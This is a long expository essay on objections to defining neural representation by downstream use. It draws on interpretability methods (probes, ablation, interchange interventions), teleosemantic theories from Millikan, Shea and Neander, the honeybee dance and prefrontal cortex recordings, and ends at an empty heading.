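# Objections to Defining Neural Representation by Downstream Use

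## Activations, decoding and the idea of representation

In neuroscience, machine learning and the philosophy of mind, a representation is an internal state that stands for something else. The firing of certain cells in a rat's brain may stand for the rat's place in a maze, and a list of numbers inside an image classifier may stand for the presence of a dog. Researchers use these states to explain how brains and artificial neural networks work, but there is less agreement about what makes a state a representation. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) note in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that neuroscientists report high uncertainty about which findings count as evidence of representation.

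Under the use criterion, a pattern of activity represents something only if later processing uses it as a representation of that thing. Philosophers have built theories of mental content on this idea, and researchers who study how artificial networks work often appeal to it when their measurements don't settle a question. Most objections to the criterion are based on how networks store and transmit information.

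### Patterns, directions and probes

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it. The numbers that a group of units produces for one input form an activation pattern. This pattern is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, and one can plot it as a point in a space with one axis per unit. For a brain, the entries might be the firing rates of the recorded neurons. Real patterns can have thousands of entries, but two are enough to explain the basic ideas.

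Suppose a small network receives pictures of red and blue dots and must output the total number of dots. Its middle layer has two units. The first unit's value equals the number of red dots, and the second's equals the number of blue dots. A picture with three red dots and one blue dot gives the pattern (3, 1), and a picture with two red and five blue gives (2, 5). The output unit adds the two entries, so the outputs are 4 and 7.

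A direction in activation space is a line along which patterns can differ. Multiplying each entry of a pattern by the matching entry of a direction and adding the products gives a single number. For the pattern (3, 1), the direction (1, 1) gives 3 + 1 = 4, the total number of dots. The direction (1, −1) gives 3 − 1 = 2, the surplus of red over blue. The total and the surplus each have a direction, although no single unit in the middle layer holds either one. Much work on language models relies on the hypothesis that networks encode concepts along such directions.

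A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to recover some quantity from activation patterns. To probe the dots network for the surplus of red, the researcher runs many pictures through it, records the pattern and the true surplus for each, and fits two weights so that the weighted sum of the entries comes as close as possible to the surplus. Weights of 1 and −1 fit perfectly, so the surplus is decodable. But the output unit only adds the entries, so the network outputs 4 for both (3, 1) and (2, 2), even though their surpluses are 2 and 0. For a given total, the surplus makes no difference to the output.

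Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, found a related gap in a small model they had trained to report the largest number so far in a sequence. Their probe recovered the value of each number almost perfectly (R² = 0.981, where 1 is a perfect fit), but its direction had little in common with the direction that mattered when the model compared numbers. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.216, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

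### Changing the activations

Researchers test whether the rest of a network depends on a state by changing the state and watching the output. The crudest way is ablation, which removes the state's contribution. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists two common forms. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs. In the dots network, zeroing the blue unit turns (2, 5) into (2, 0), and the output falls from 7 to 2. If the blue unit's average over all pictures is 3, mean ablation gives (2, 3) and an output of 5.

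Zero ablation can mislead, because a unit that put out 5 for every picture would have produced the same fall from 7 to 2 while carrying no information. Mean ablation would have exposed this, since replacing a constant with its average changes nothing. It also helps to check which predictions the ablation affects. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) zeroed the part of the activations that tracks the length of the current line of text in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The effect on the model's predictions was large only where a line break came next, as one would expect if that part carried line length and little else.

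An interchange intervention is a sharper test than ablation because it replaces a unit's value with the value from another input instead of a blank. Suppose we run the network on the picture with pattern (3, 1) but replace the second entry with the 5 from the other picture. The pattern becomes (3, 5) and the output becomes 8, which is the right answer for three red dots and five blue ones, a picture the network never received. If the second unit carries the number of blue dots, we should expect exactly 8 from this swap, but we can expect only some sort of harm from ablation.

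The same operation works on directions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a version that uses an invertible map to convert the activations to new coordinates, makes the swap there and then converts them back. In the dots network, (3, 1) becomes a total of 4 and a surplus of 2, and (2, 5) becomes a total of 7 and a surplus of −3. Putting the second picture's total into the first gives a total of 7 and a surplus of 2, which converts back to (4.5, 2.5), and the output changes to 7. Swapping the surplus instead gives (0.5, 3.5) and leaves the output at 4. Only the total affects the output, although a probe can decode both without error.

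### Vehicle and content

"Representation" can mean either a physical state that stands for something or what that state stands for. Philosophers call the state the vehicle and what it stands for the content. In the dots network, the value of the second unit is a vehicle and the number of blue dots is its content.

The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* argues that researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, often blur content and vehicle when they speak of "features". In some passages of their papers, a feature is a thing inside the network, such as a curve detector with weighted connections to other detectors. In others, it is a thing in the picture, such as a dog's snout or the colour red. The essay recommends separating what a network represents from which part of the network carries it. The same content can have different vehicles. For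 example, the dots network carries the total along a direction that spans two units, but another network might devote one unit to it.

A use criterion may be a claim about which states are vehicles, so that a state nothing uses represents nothing. Or it may be a claim about content, so that what a state represents depends on what later processing does with it. Someone could accept the claim about content for states that are in use and still doubt the claim about vehicles.

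### Information, usable format and actual use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the ways their fields talk about representation into three conceptions.

Under the most permissive definition of representation, a state represents whatever it carries information about. The state only has to depend statistically on that thing, and the dependence must not be spurious. Pohl and colleagues measure how much information a neural response r carries about a feature s with a ratio they call sensitivity, I(s; r) / H(s). H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature before one looks at the response, and I(s; r), the mutual information, is the amount of that uncertainty the response removes. If half the apples in an experiment are ripe, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether each apple is ripe. A response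 that is always stronger for ripe apples removes the whole bit and scores 1, and a response unrelated to ripeness scores 0.

This conception works well in machine learning. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), the field ordinarily uses "representation" to mean an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. With this definition, an engineer can compare the encodings in two networks without first settling what representation really is.

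For other purposes, this conception makes representation far too common. Heart rate rises with excitement or anxiety, so it depends statistically on how excited a person is, and Baker and colleagues point out that it would therefore represent excitement. Green leaves would likewise represent past sunlight. Mutual information is also symmetric, with I(s; r) equal to I(r; s), so if heart rate represents excitement, excitement equally represents heart rate, and causes and effects generally represent each other. Anyone who thinks that a brain represents the world in a richer sense than a leaf does will need a further condition.

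Information alone also does very little to determine content. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Their activity carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of visual texture, and the statistics give no reason to choose one of these as the content. The conception also leaves no room for error. People who put on prism glasses that flip the image at first reach to the wrong side of things. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where those things are, but their internal states carry as much information about the scene as before.

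The middle conception requires information that the system could use, meaning that the information bears on the system's goals, comes in a usable format, or both. Information can meet one of these conditions without the other. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, which matters for many tasks but takes a great deal of further processing to extract. For a rat in a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to decode but irrelevant to finding the food. Neuroscientists commonly test for usable format with a linear probe, on the assumption that a later stage of processing can at least compute a weighted sum. By that standard, information about the surplus of red dots is in an ideal format. Baker and colleagues stress that such a test can establish only potential use, and even that depends on the researcher's assumptions about the system's tasks and about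 what its later stages can decode.

The third conception requires that the system actually use the state. When a subject watches a field of moving dots and has to judge their overall direction, many states in the subject's nervous system carry information about motion, some of it only about single dots or clusters. Perhaps only a few of these states contribute to the judgement, and only those count as representations on this conception. The middle temporal area of the brain qualifies in monkeys because intervening on it influences the animals' decisions in such tasks. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a region that activity merely spills over into, which would not qualify even though it would carry information about the stimulus.

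The use criterion turns this third conception into a requirement for all representation, or at least all genuine representation. Baker and colleagues instead hold that the three conceptions suit different research projects and that none is more correct than the others. So a defender of the criterion has to show that a state that isn't used downstream lacks something representation needs.

### A hundred properties or one variable

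Few people will mind giving up the idea that a heart rate represents excitement. The downstream-use criterion matters more when people agree that a network represents something but disagree about what it represents.

Suppose a network produces one activation pattern for each whole number from 1 to 100, and the patterns lie along a curve. With two units, the curve could be a half-circle, with the pattern for n at an angle of 1.8n degrees, at the point (cos 1.8n°, sin 1.8n°). The pattern for 1 is very close to (1, 0), 25 is at about (0.71, 0.71), 50 is at (0, 1) and 100 is at (−1, 0). A curve or surface that contains the patterns for one concept is called a manifold.

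One can take the curve as property encoding, in which a pattern marks that something falls in a discrete category, so that there would be a hundred properties, such as being 1 or being 2. Or one can take it as variable encoding, in which a pattern carries the value of a continuous quantity, and there is one quantity with a hundred observed values. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar mathematical distinction between an atomic feature, whose set of values is a single point, and a continuous feature, whose values fill an interval.

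The hundred points fit both descriptions. Multiplying a pattern by (0, 1) entry by entry and adding the results gives exactly 1 for the number 50 and about 0.9995 for 49 and 51, so a detector with a threshold of 0.9999 fires only for 50. Ninety-nine more detectors of the same design can identify the other numbers. One can also recover n by measuring the angle in degrees and dividing by 1.8.

The same choice arises in trained language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that the numbers 0 to 99 lie on a helix in three of them. Gurnee and colleagues found that character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and they say that one can understand this curve as a family of discrete features or as a one-dimensional manifold.

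Better tools for finding features do not obviously help. A sparse autoencoder is a model that breaks activations down into a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained to reconstruct points on a circle could keep reducing their error by covering it with more and narrower features, and that the improvement levelled off only after dozens of features. The number of discrete features found on a curve therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), suggested looking for continuity instead. If the pattern for "midnight on Tuesday" lay between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous representation.

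Looking at what later layers do with the curve seems a more direct way to decide. Two networks could share the half-circle but differ in what follows it. In one, the next layer consists of the hundred detectors, each of which triggers its own memorised response. In the other, a single unit takes only the first coordinate, which falls steadily as n rises, and the network uses it to tell which of two numbers is larger. If we insert a pattern halfway along the curve between 49 and 50 into each network, none of the hundred detectors in the first fires, because the pattern's product with either neighbour is about 0.99988, just under the threshold. In the second, the unit's value lies between its values for 49 and 50, so the network ranks the new pattern above 49 and below 50. The curve therefore works as a set of labels in the first network and as a quantity in the second. Since the activation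 patterns for the hundred numbers are identical in both, the difference has to lie in the later layers.

That is the appeal of the criterion, but the example also shows most of its difficulties. One network could have both the detectors and the comparing unit, and we would then have to decide which one's use counts. For whole numbers from 1 to 100, a table with an entry for every pair gives the same answers as a comparison of two quantities, so whether the criterion is met may depend on the level at which we describe the use. The halfway pattern separated the two networks, but no input produces it, which raises the question of what kind of test can show use. If neither of the later layers existed, the half-circle would still be there, and every number on it could still be decoded perfectly. It is unclear whether the network would then represent the numbers or whether a researcher could only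 find them there.

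## Stating the use criterion and the reasons for it

The use criterion can be a claim about what makes something a representation or about what determines its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls these the representational status question and the content-determination question. Whether the half-circle of numbers represents anything when no later layer reads it depends on which claim is meant. Someone who holds that use settles only content can still call the half-circle a representation, because it carries information about numbers, but must then explain what content it has while nothing uses it, or accept that it has no definite content.

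A weaker claim is that use determines whether an encoding is a property encoding or a variable encoding. Someone who holds only this claim can accept that the half-circle represents the numbers regardless of what later layers do with it, and examine those layers only to determine which kind of encoding it is. A convincing example of a representation that nothing uses would refute the claim about status but not this weaker one.

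Each of these claims can be read as a definition or as a rule of evidence. Suppose a researcher sees the half-circle and concludes from its smooth shape alone that the network represents numbers as a quantity. If use defines the encoding, the researcher is in effect predicting how the later layers work, and is wrong if those layers consist of a hundred separate detectors. If use is only evidence, the shape may be evidence too, and the researcher could be right even about a network with no later layers. The definition is harder to defend, because its defenders must argue that nothing besides use could determine how the network represents numbers.

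### Effect, disposition and history

"Use" is also ambiguous. On the strictest reading, a state represents only on the occasions when it changes something downstream. Line-length activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku had much effect only just before a line break, so on this reading the model would, oddly, represent line length near the end of each line and stop representing it in between. It seems better to treat use as a disposition and say that the model uses the state throughout, because the state would change the prediction if a line break were due. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in the brain, where neurons in the prefrontal cortex may hold something in working memory that the animal never gets a chance to act on.

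Defining function by dispositions makes it hard to account for damage. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we call the gland damaged, but it no longer has the disposition to do so. To allow for malfunction, many philosophers define a part's function by history, as whatever earlier parts of its type did that led natural selection to preserve the type. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose theory of representation rests on this idea, writes that her definition of "proper function" "looks to history rather than merely to present properties or dispositions". Learning can take the place of natural selection, and presumably so can the training of a network.

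A thought experiment by Donald Davidson raises an objection to the historical reading. A chance collision of particles produces Swampman, an exact physical replica of Davidson with no past. Davidson's friends could not tell the two apart, yet nothing in Swampman's head has a history of selection, so on the historical reading his thoughts are not about anything. Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan and Karen Neander, another philosopher who bases content on function, answer that the intuition is mistaken, much as it was natural but mistaken in 1700 to think that there could be water without H2O.

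Artificial networks provide a more realistic case. The output unit of the dots network needs only two weights of 1. An engineer could find them by training, write them in by hand or draw them from a random-number generator, and the activations and outputs would be the same each time. On a historical reading, the trained weights have a function because training kept what reduced the error. The handwritten weights also have one if the theory accepts design as a source of functions. The random weights have none, at least until someone keeps the network because it counts well. No experiment on the activations could reveal this difference. Someone who takes use to be a present effect or a disposition will treat all three networks alike.

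### Millikan and the honeybee dance

Millikan's theory defines representation partly by how it was used in the past. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, every representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and one or more consumers, which respond to it. Selection or learning has shaped producer and consumers to cooperate. The representation's content is what had to be true of the world for the consumers to do their job in the way that explains why such consumers exist.

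The honeybee dance is one of Millikan's standard examples. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and repeatedly runs in a straight line on the vertical comb while waggling its body. The angle of the run from the vertical equals the angle between the direction of the sun and the direction of the food. If the food is in the direction of the sun, the bee runs straight up the comb, and if the food is 45° to the right of the sun, the bee runs 45° to the right of vertical. The longer the run lasts, the farther away the food is.

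Suppose a bee makes a run 45° to the right of vertical, whose duration corresponds to 600 metres. The consumers are the bees that follow the dance and fly out, and their function is to bring back food. Followers of this sort of dance flew 600 metres at 45° to the right of the sun and found nectar on the past occasions that helped such bees survive and reproduce. Their success depended on the nectar being there, so the content of the dance is that there is nectar at that place. The same reasoning applies to other dances. If the run turns by ten degrees, the place it represents turns by ten degrees around the hive. Millikan calls this systematic correspondence a mapping rule, and it gives content even to a dance no bee has performed before.

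The rule is a mapping that depends on function, not on how often dances and nectar go together. Mann and Pain insist on this distinction between function-dependent mapping and natural covariance in their defence of theories like Millikan's. The correspondence must have held often enough in the past for consumers to benefit, but it may fail on many particular days. If a farmer mows the meadow after the forager leaves it, the dance is false. Followers also need oxygen to reach the nectar, which raises the worry that the dance represents oxygen too. Several interpreters reply that only conditions specific to the dance count, and oxygen is present whether or not any bee is dancing.

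In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) distinguishes descriptive representations from directive ones. A descriptive representation, such as an inventory of groceries, is wrong if the world doesn't match it. The world is supposed to come to match a directive one, such as a shopping list. The bee dance describes where the nectar is and, because of how followers respond to it, also directs them there.

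All this assumes that followers use the dance, which biologists have disputed. In the 1970s, Adrian Wenner and colleagues argued that recruits search for the odours of a feeding site, which returning foragers carry into the hive. According to *How Animals Communicate*, they conceded that the dance correlates with the distance and direction of food, but regarded the correlation as a kind of accident. If they were right, the dance would not represent the food's location on Millikan's account, even though a biologist could work out that location by measuring the dance.

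A later experiment, reported in Scientific American, counts against Wenner's view. Harald Esch and colleagues trained foragers to fly through an eight-metre tunnel to a feeder beyond its far end. When these foragers danced, the recruits set off in the right direction but flew too far. The researchers concluded that bees measure distance by the amount of image motion they see during a flight, and that the tunnel had made the trip seem longer than it was. Recruits that relied only on the feeder's smell would have had no reason to fly past it. Some researchers still deny that followers use any geographical information in the dance, although *The language of honeybees* describes the classical interpretation as dominant. The experiment also provides a case of misrepresentation, because the dances represented a more distant place than the one the foragers had visited. The recruits erred as one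 would expect if they relied on the distance the dances indicated.

### Shea's task functions

Many brain circuits and artificial networks don't divide into producers and consumers of signals the way a beehive divides into dancers and followers. Shea (2018) therefore drops the requirement of a separate producer and consumer and starts from what the whole system achieves. The outcome must be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes barely qualifies, and one that responds only to temperature does not. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome, though Shea accepts design as a substitute. Finally, the system must produce the outcome through internal states that have an exploitable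 relation to the environment, such as a correlation or a structural correspondence.

A trained version of the dots network fits this account. It gives the right total for many different pictures, and training stabilised that behaviour. The correlation between the second unit and the number of blue dots helps to explain why the network gets the total right, so the unit represents the number of blue dots. The surplus of red over blue correlates equally well with a direction in the same layer, but that correlation doesn't help to explain the network's success. Critics complain that Shea's conditions are easy to satisfy. In the plant's case, it is not obvious that adding a response to light should make the flower-closing mechanism represent anything.

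### The cortex as receiver

Neuroscientists have reached a similar position with less interest in evolutionary history. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue that much of their field treats the experimenter as the receiver of neural signals, when it should be asking what the rest of the cortex can receive. They compare the brain to a thermostat in which a wire connects a temperature gauge to a heater. If the heater stays on while current flows, a steady current means "on". If each pulse switches the heater between on and off, the effect of a pulse depends on the heater's present state. A third heater might respond only to the precise timing of the pulses. An engineer who measures only the voltage on the wire cannot tell which kind of heater is at the other end.

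The same goes for a neuron in the primary visual cortex that fires at edges. Later areas might respond to its firing rate, to the timing of its spikes or only to a pattern across many neurons. De-Wit and colleagues conclude that if the neuron's firing rate never causes activity in the areas it projects to, the rate is not information for the brain, even if it correlates with what the animal does. The gap between what researchers can decode and what the brain can use is especially wide in brain imaging. A typical imaging voxel, the smallest volume that a scanner distinguishes, holds about 40,000 neurons in this part of the cortex. Researchers have decoded the orientation of a visual pattern by combining slight biases across many voxels. But the voxel grid comes from the scanner, and no neuron receives a voxel's average as input.

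De-Wit and colleagues sometimes treat use as evidence and sometimes as part of the definition. They write that we have "positive evidence" of information only once we can show that the brain uses a signal, but also that an idle firing rate "cannot be part of the neural code". Their appeal to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a receiver decodes each message, supports the definition less than they suggest. One can calculate the mutual information between a stimulus and a response without mentioning a receiver, so they need a separate argument for requiring one.

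### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the philosophers' conditions into tests for language models. Under these tests, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

To test for information, Harding trains a probe and measures its error on new inputs. The usual measure, cross-entropy loss, averages at least H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the property Z that remains given the activations h. The mutual information is therefore at least H(Z) minus the average loss. If half the sentences in a test have a plural subject, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether the subject is plural. A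 high loss doesn't show that the activations lack the information, because a better probe might exist.

To test whether a system uses information, we remove the information and check whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires a change to the activations that makes every successful probe of a plausible kind less certain about the property. Plausible probes might be linear ones that are no larger than necessary. The change must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the system was using the information.

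The words "in the way one would expect" matter. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the change has removed information about number, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", it still separates singular from plural, even though its performance may have suffered.

To test for misrepresentation, Harding reverses the procedure. Suppose that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that the probes' outputs shift towards "noun" while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If the suspicion is right, the model should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.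 The example is made up, and Harding admits that real experiments can only approximate the procedure, since no one can train every plausible probe or control for every other property.

Harding stipulates the task and a measure of how well the system performs it, so the tests do not depend on how the system came about. A random network that counted dots would pass them, just as a trained one would. Harding calls the three conditions building blocks for a theory of representation and does not offer a definition.

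Rosa Cao's *Putting representations to use* (2022) ties representation more closely to research practice. A state counts as a representation if researchers can reliably pick it out with some probe and can intervene on it with the effects they would expect from its supposed role. Harding likens the three-condition approach to this "representational pragmatism", which does not seek a single account of representation for every purpose. In a workshop talk, *What are representations for?* (2022), Cao distinguished four notions of representation, among them conscious thoughts, neural activity that merely covaries with something, and signals that carry information for a user. The use criterion is about signals of this last kind. In a discussion published by The Transmitter (2025), Cao was content for neuroscientists to call other things representations, and objected only to equivocation that passes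 for an explanation. Edouard Machery replied that neuroscientists do keep the senses apart.

### What use is supposed to add

The use criterion excludes correlations that the system does not use, such as the surplus ones in the dots network. It can also explain error, which is a problem for theories that equate content with cause. Suppose a state represents cats just when only cats cause it. If a small fox then causes Joan to believe that a cat is in the garden, small foxes are among the causes of that state, so its content becomes "a cat or a small fox" and Joan has made no mistake. Any possible error would widen the content in the same way and so would not count as an error. A use theorist can look at the state's effects instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that when someone grasps at thin air, some internal state has had the effect it would properly have if an object were there.

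A representation's present causal effects are not enough to account for error, because a failed grasp is as much an effect as a successful one. The theory also needs a standard of success, which Millikan takes from history and Harding from the task. But a theory with such a standard need not define content by use. Neander, who also appeals to function, can exclude idle correlations and allow for error by asking what the producer of a representation has the function of responding to. The arguments from idle correlations and error therefore support the use criterion over one based on information alone, but not over every rival.

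The argument from explanation is more specific. One of Cao's slides quotes the neuroscientist Florian Engert on the brain: "You get spikes in … you get spikes out." A complete account of the spikes would predict every movement of an animal without mentioning content, but content explains why the movements suit the animal's surroundings. Bees that follow a dance reach the nectar because the dance matched its location, and they miss it when the match fails. If no bee responded to the dance, a match between dance and nectar could not explain where any bee went. This is probably the best reason for the criterion, though it covers only explanations of what a system does. Baker and colleagues point out that an engineer retraining a network for a new task needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it.

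### Structure and causes as rivals

Robert Cummins rejects both use theories and causal theories of content, as Millikan notes in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*. For Cummins, a representation gets its content from its structure, as a street map does. Someone who uses a map of Paris to get around Lyon has a good map but has applied it to the wrong target. Use determines the target, so error is a mismatch between the target and the content. A theory in which use also determines the content seems to leave nothing that could mismatch the target.

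But one structure can correspond to many others. The order of the patterns along the half-circle mirrors the order of the numbers from 1 to 100, the order of the years in a century and, read from the other end, a countdown. Something has to select one of these correspondences, and use is the obvious candidate. Many supporters of structural representation agree. Artiga (2026) defines their position as the view that structural representations are a distinctive and paradigmatic kind because a system exploits a structural correspondence to accomplish a task. On that definition, the theory describes what a system uses, so it is not an alternative to the use criterion.

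Neander's theory is a more direct rival. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls it by far the most developed version of the view that the producer's function should count for more than the consumer's in fixing content. On this theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. A red object's colour and the light from it both cause the state. Neander therefore adds a condition that excludes the light, because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the colour and not the other way round. The same condition would let the foragers in the tunnel misrepresent distance, since selection presumably favoured a response to image motion as a means of tracking distance.

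The two theories differ over the kimu, creatures that Paul Pietroski invented. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy it, and climb the nearest hill every morning to see the rising sun or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection preserves the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf, because that is what made the behaviour beneficial. This explanation of the behaviour's success seems to leave out red, which is what the state responds to. On Neander's theory, the state means that something is red. The kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

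Millikan accepts the result but answers that causing a state is different from being its content. Otherwise a tortoise could hardly represent something as food, since nutritiousness is invisible and cannot itself cause a perceptual state. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red, although wanting to see red is surely reason enough. The red flag shows what triggers the state, which both sides already agreed on, but they disagree about what content is for. The absence of snorf explains why the kimu have the habit, but redness better predicts what they will do tomorrow. For researchers who want to predict how a network will behave on an unfamiliar input, there is therefore a strong case for defining content by input.

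Consumer theories have also had to give the producer a role in fixing content. Critics, usually discussing the frog's prey detector, object that the consumer's success depends on too many conditions for all of them to be part of the content. For example, bees benefited from nectar only when it was free of deadly parasites, so perhaps the dance represents parasite-free nectar. Millikan replies that a representation can have such specific content only if its producer has the function of matching it to that specific condition, which requires some sensitivity to signs of the condition. Foragers that cannot detect the parasites do not meet this requirement. The reply works, but it means that the consumer's success alone no longer fixes the content. Withrington includes a role for the producer in a theory of animal signals, on which a signal must represent something that both benefits the receiver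 and is among the normal causes of the signalling.

Standard theories in vision science hold that the visual system represents surface features, such as colour and shape, before it represents anything of direct biological value. Neander objects that Millikan's theory can skip the surface features and assign only the valuable property as content. A consumer theorist could answer that the early stages of vision have their own consumers. The next stage of visual processing may need accurate information about an edge or a colour to do its job, even if the muscles that eventually respond need only the presence of food to do theirs. This answer restores surface features to the content, but it makes the content depend on which consumer one considers.

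## Choosing a consumer when several read one activation pattern

Bee dances suit a theory that bases content on the consumer, because all the bees that follow a dance do much the same thing with it. In a network, a consumer is any later process that takes an activation pattern as input and acts on it. One pattern may have thousands of consumers, and they may use it in different ways. A use criterion then seems to give the pattern several contents at once, unless there is some reason to prefer one consumer.

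Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that nature supplies no such reason, and that the content of neural representations therefore depends partly on what researchers choose to focus on. They start from two neurons whose firing depends on two features of the world, X and Y:

n₁ = X/2 + Y/2

n₂ = X/2 − Y/2

If X is 4 and Y is 2, the neurons fire at 3 and 1. Recovering either X or Y requires both rates. X is their sum, 4, and Y is their difference, 2. The first rate alone isn't enough, because it would also be 3 if X were 6 and Y were 0.

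In the dots network, X is the total number of dots and Y is the surplus of red over blue. The output unit used only the total, so the use criterion excluded the surplus. But we could add a second output unit, with weights of 1 and −1, that computes the surplus. The pattern (3, 1) would then have two consumers, and the criterion would have to count both the total and the surplus as its contents.

Hacohen and Vishne call directions such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) coding dimensions and stress that the two are perpendicular. A pattern can therefore be wrong about one feature and right about the other. If noise turns (3, 1) into (3.5, 0.5), the sum is still 4, but the difference rises from 2 to 3.

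### Motion and colour in the prefrontal cortex

Their main laboratory example is an experiment on two macaque monkeys, reported in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). The monkeys watched a field of red and green dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right. A cue on each trial indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of the motion and the balance of colours varied randomly across trials. The monkeys' choices depended strongly on the feature they had to judge and weakly on the other.

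The team analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-units (recordings that mix the activity of several nearby cells). A typical neuron responded to some mixture of motion, colour, context and the coming choice, but the team found a separate axis for each in the activity of the whole population. Motion shifted the activity along its axis by a similar amount whether the monkey was judging motion or ignoring it. Strong motion that the monkey was ignoring shifted the activity more than moderate motion that it was judging, although only the moderate motion had much effect on its choice.

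Hacohen and Vishne conclude that a single neural state represents motion and colour at the same time. The evidence is less direct than in the example with two neurons. Mante and colleagues recorded most of the units in separate sessions and pooled them afterwards, so the population state is a composite. They also made the axes perpendicular during the analysis, so the exact right angles are not a finding. In one of the two monkeys, the pattern for colour closely resembled the pattern for choice. A later study, *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, by Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), found that the prefrontal code for both relevant and irrelevant inputs has several dimensions and changes over time. This supports the claim that the population carries several kinds of information at once, but not that each kind has one fixed axis.

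The two contents also may not have two consumers. To explain their recordings, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, on a similar task. Its only output was a weighted sum of the activity of all its units. In each context, the network's resting states formed a line, and evidence for a choice moved the state along that line. A brief pulse of motion pushed the state off the line by about the same amount in both contexts. The network then settled back onto the line at a point that depended on a direction the team calls the selection vector, which changed with the context.

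As a two-dimensional example, suppose the line runs along (1, 0) and a pulse of motion moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Let the selection vector be (1, 1) in the motion task and (1, −1) in the colour task. As the state settles back to the line, its dot product with the selection vector stays constant. In the motion task the dot product is 2, and the only point on the line with that value is (2, 0), so the pulse ends up as two units of evidence. In the colour task the dot product is 0, so the state returns to (0, 0) and the pulse has no lasting effect.

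If the cortex works in this way, motion and colour have one consumer that uses the same population differently on different trials. On the dispositional reading of use, this consumer uses the motion signal even on colour trials, because that signal would have influenced the choice if the cue had been different. Anyone who makes content relative to a consumer may therefore also have to specify the conditions in which it is operating. The comparison between the network and the brain is imperfect, though, because the motion and colour signals in the monkeys faded before the dots disappeared, while those in the network lasted as long as the input.

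### Why two contents might require a human choice

Hacohen and Vishne's argument has five steps.

1. Representation is exclusive: to represent X is to represent only X.
2. Neuroscientists treat one population state as a representation of X and also as a representation of Y.
3. An exclusive relation can hold between one thing and two others only if each instance is relative to a different factor.
4. Nature may provide two such factors, but it does not single out either of them.
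5. Only a researcher who attends to one factor at a time can do that, so the content depends partly on the researcher.

They compare representation to legal marriage, which is exclusive in most countries, rather than to friendship, which isn't. Their more substantial reason for the first step is that representations can be wrong. If a neuron fires strongly at a green object moving left, its response is incorrect if it represents red, but correct if it represents "red or moving left". The same firing cannot be both correct and incorrect, so the neuron cannot have both contents without some further qualification.

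It seems better to grant the first three steps than to try to avoid the problem by giving the state a single, larger content, such as "X is 4 and Y is 2". The noisy pattern (3.5, 0.5) would then simply be false, and we could no longer say that it was right about X and wrong about Y.

For the third step, Hacohen and Vishne imagine someone who is legally married to one person in one country and to another person in a second country. Each marriage is exclusive relative to its own country. Two functions or two downstream effects of a neural state could correspond to the two countries, and they expect most theories of content to offer something of the kind. They object that both effects exist, and that somebody has to choose to consider one without the other. They write that "Mother Nature doesn't really do localizations". If the two countries merged and kept the rule of one spouse per person,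 the person would be married to neither spouse. The argument covers only the representations that neuroscientists speak of, and they do not deny that thoughts might have content independently of anyone's interests.

### Content relative to a consumer

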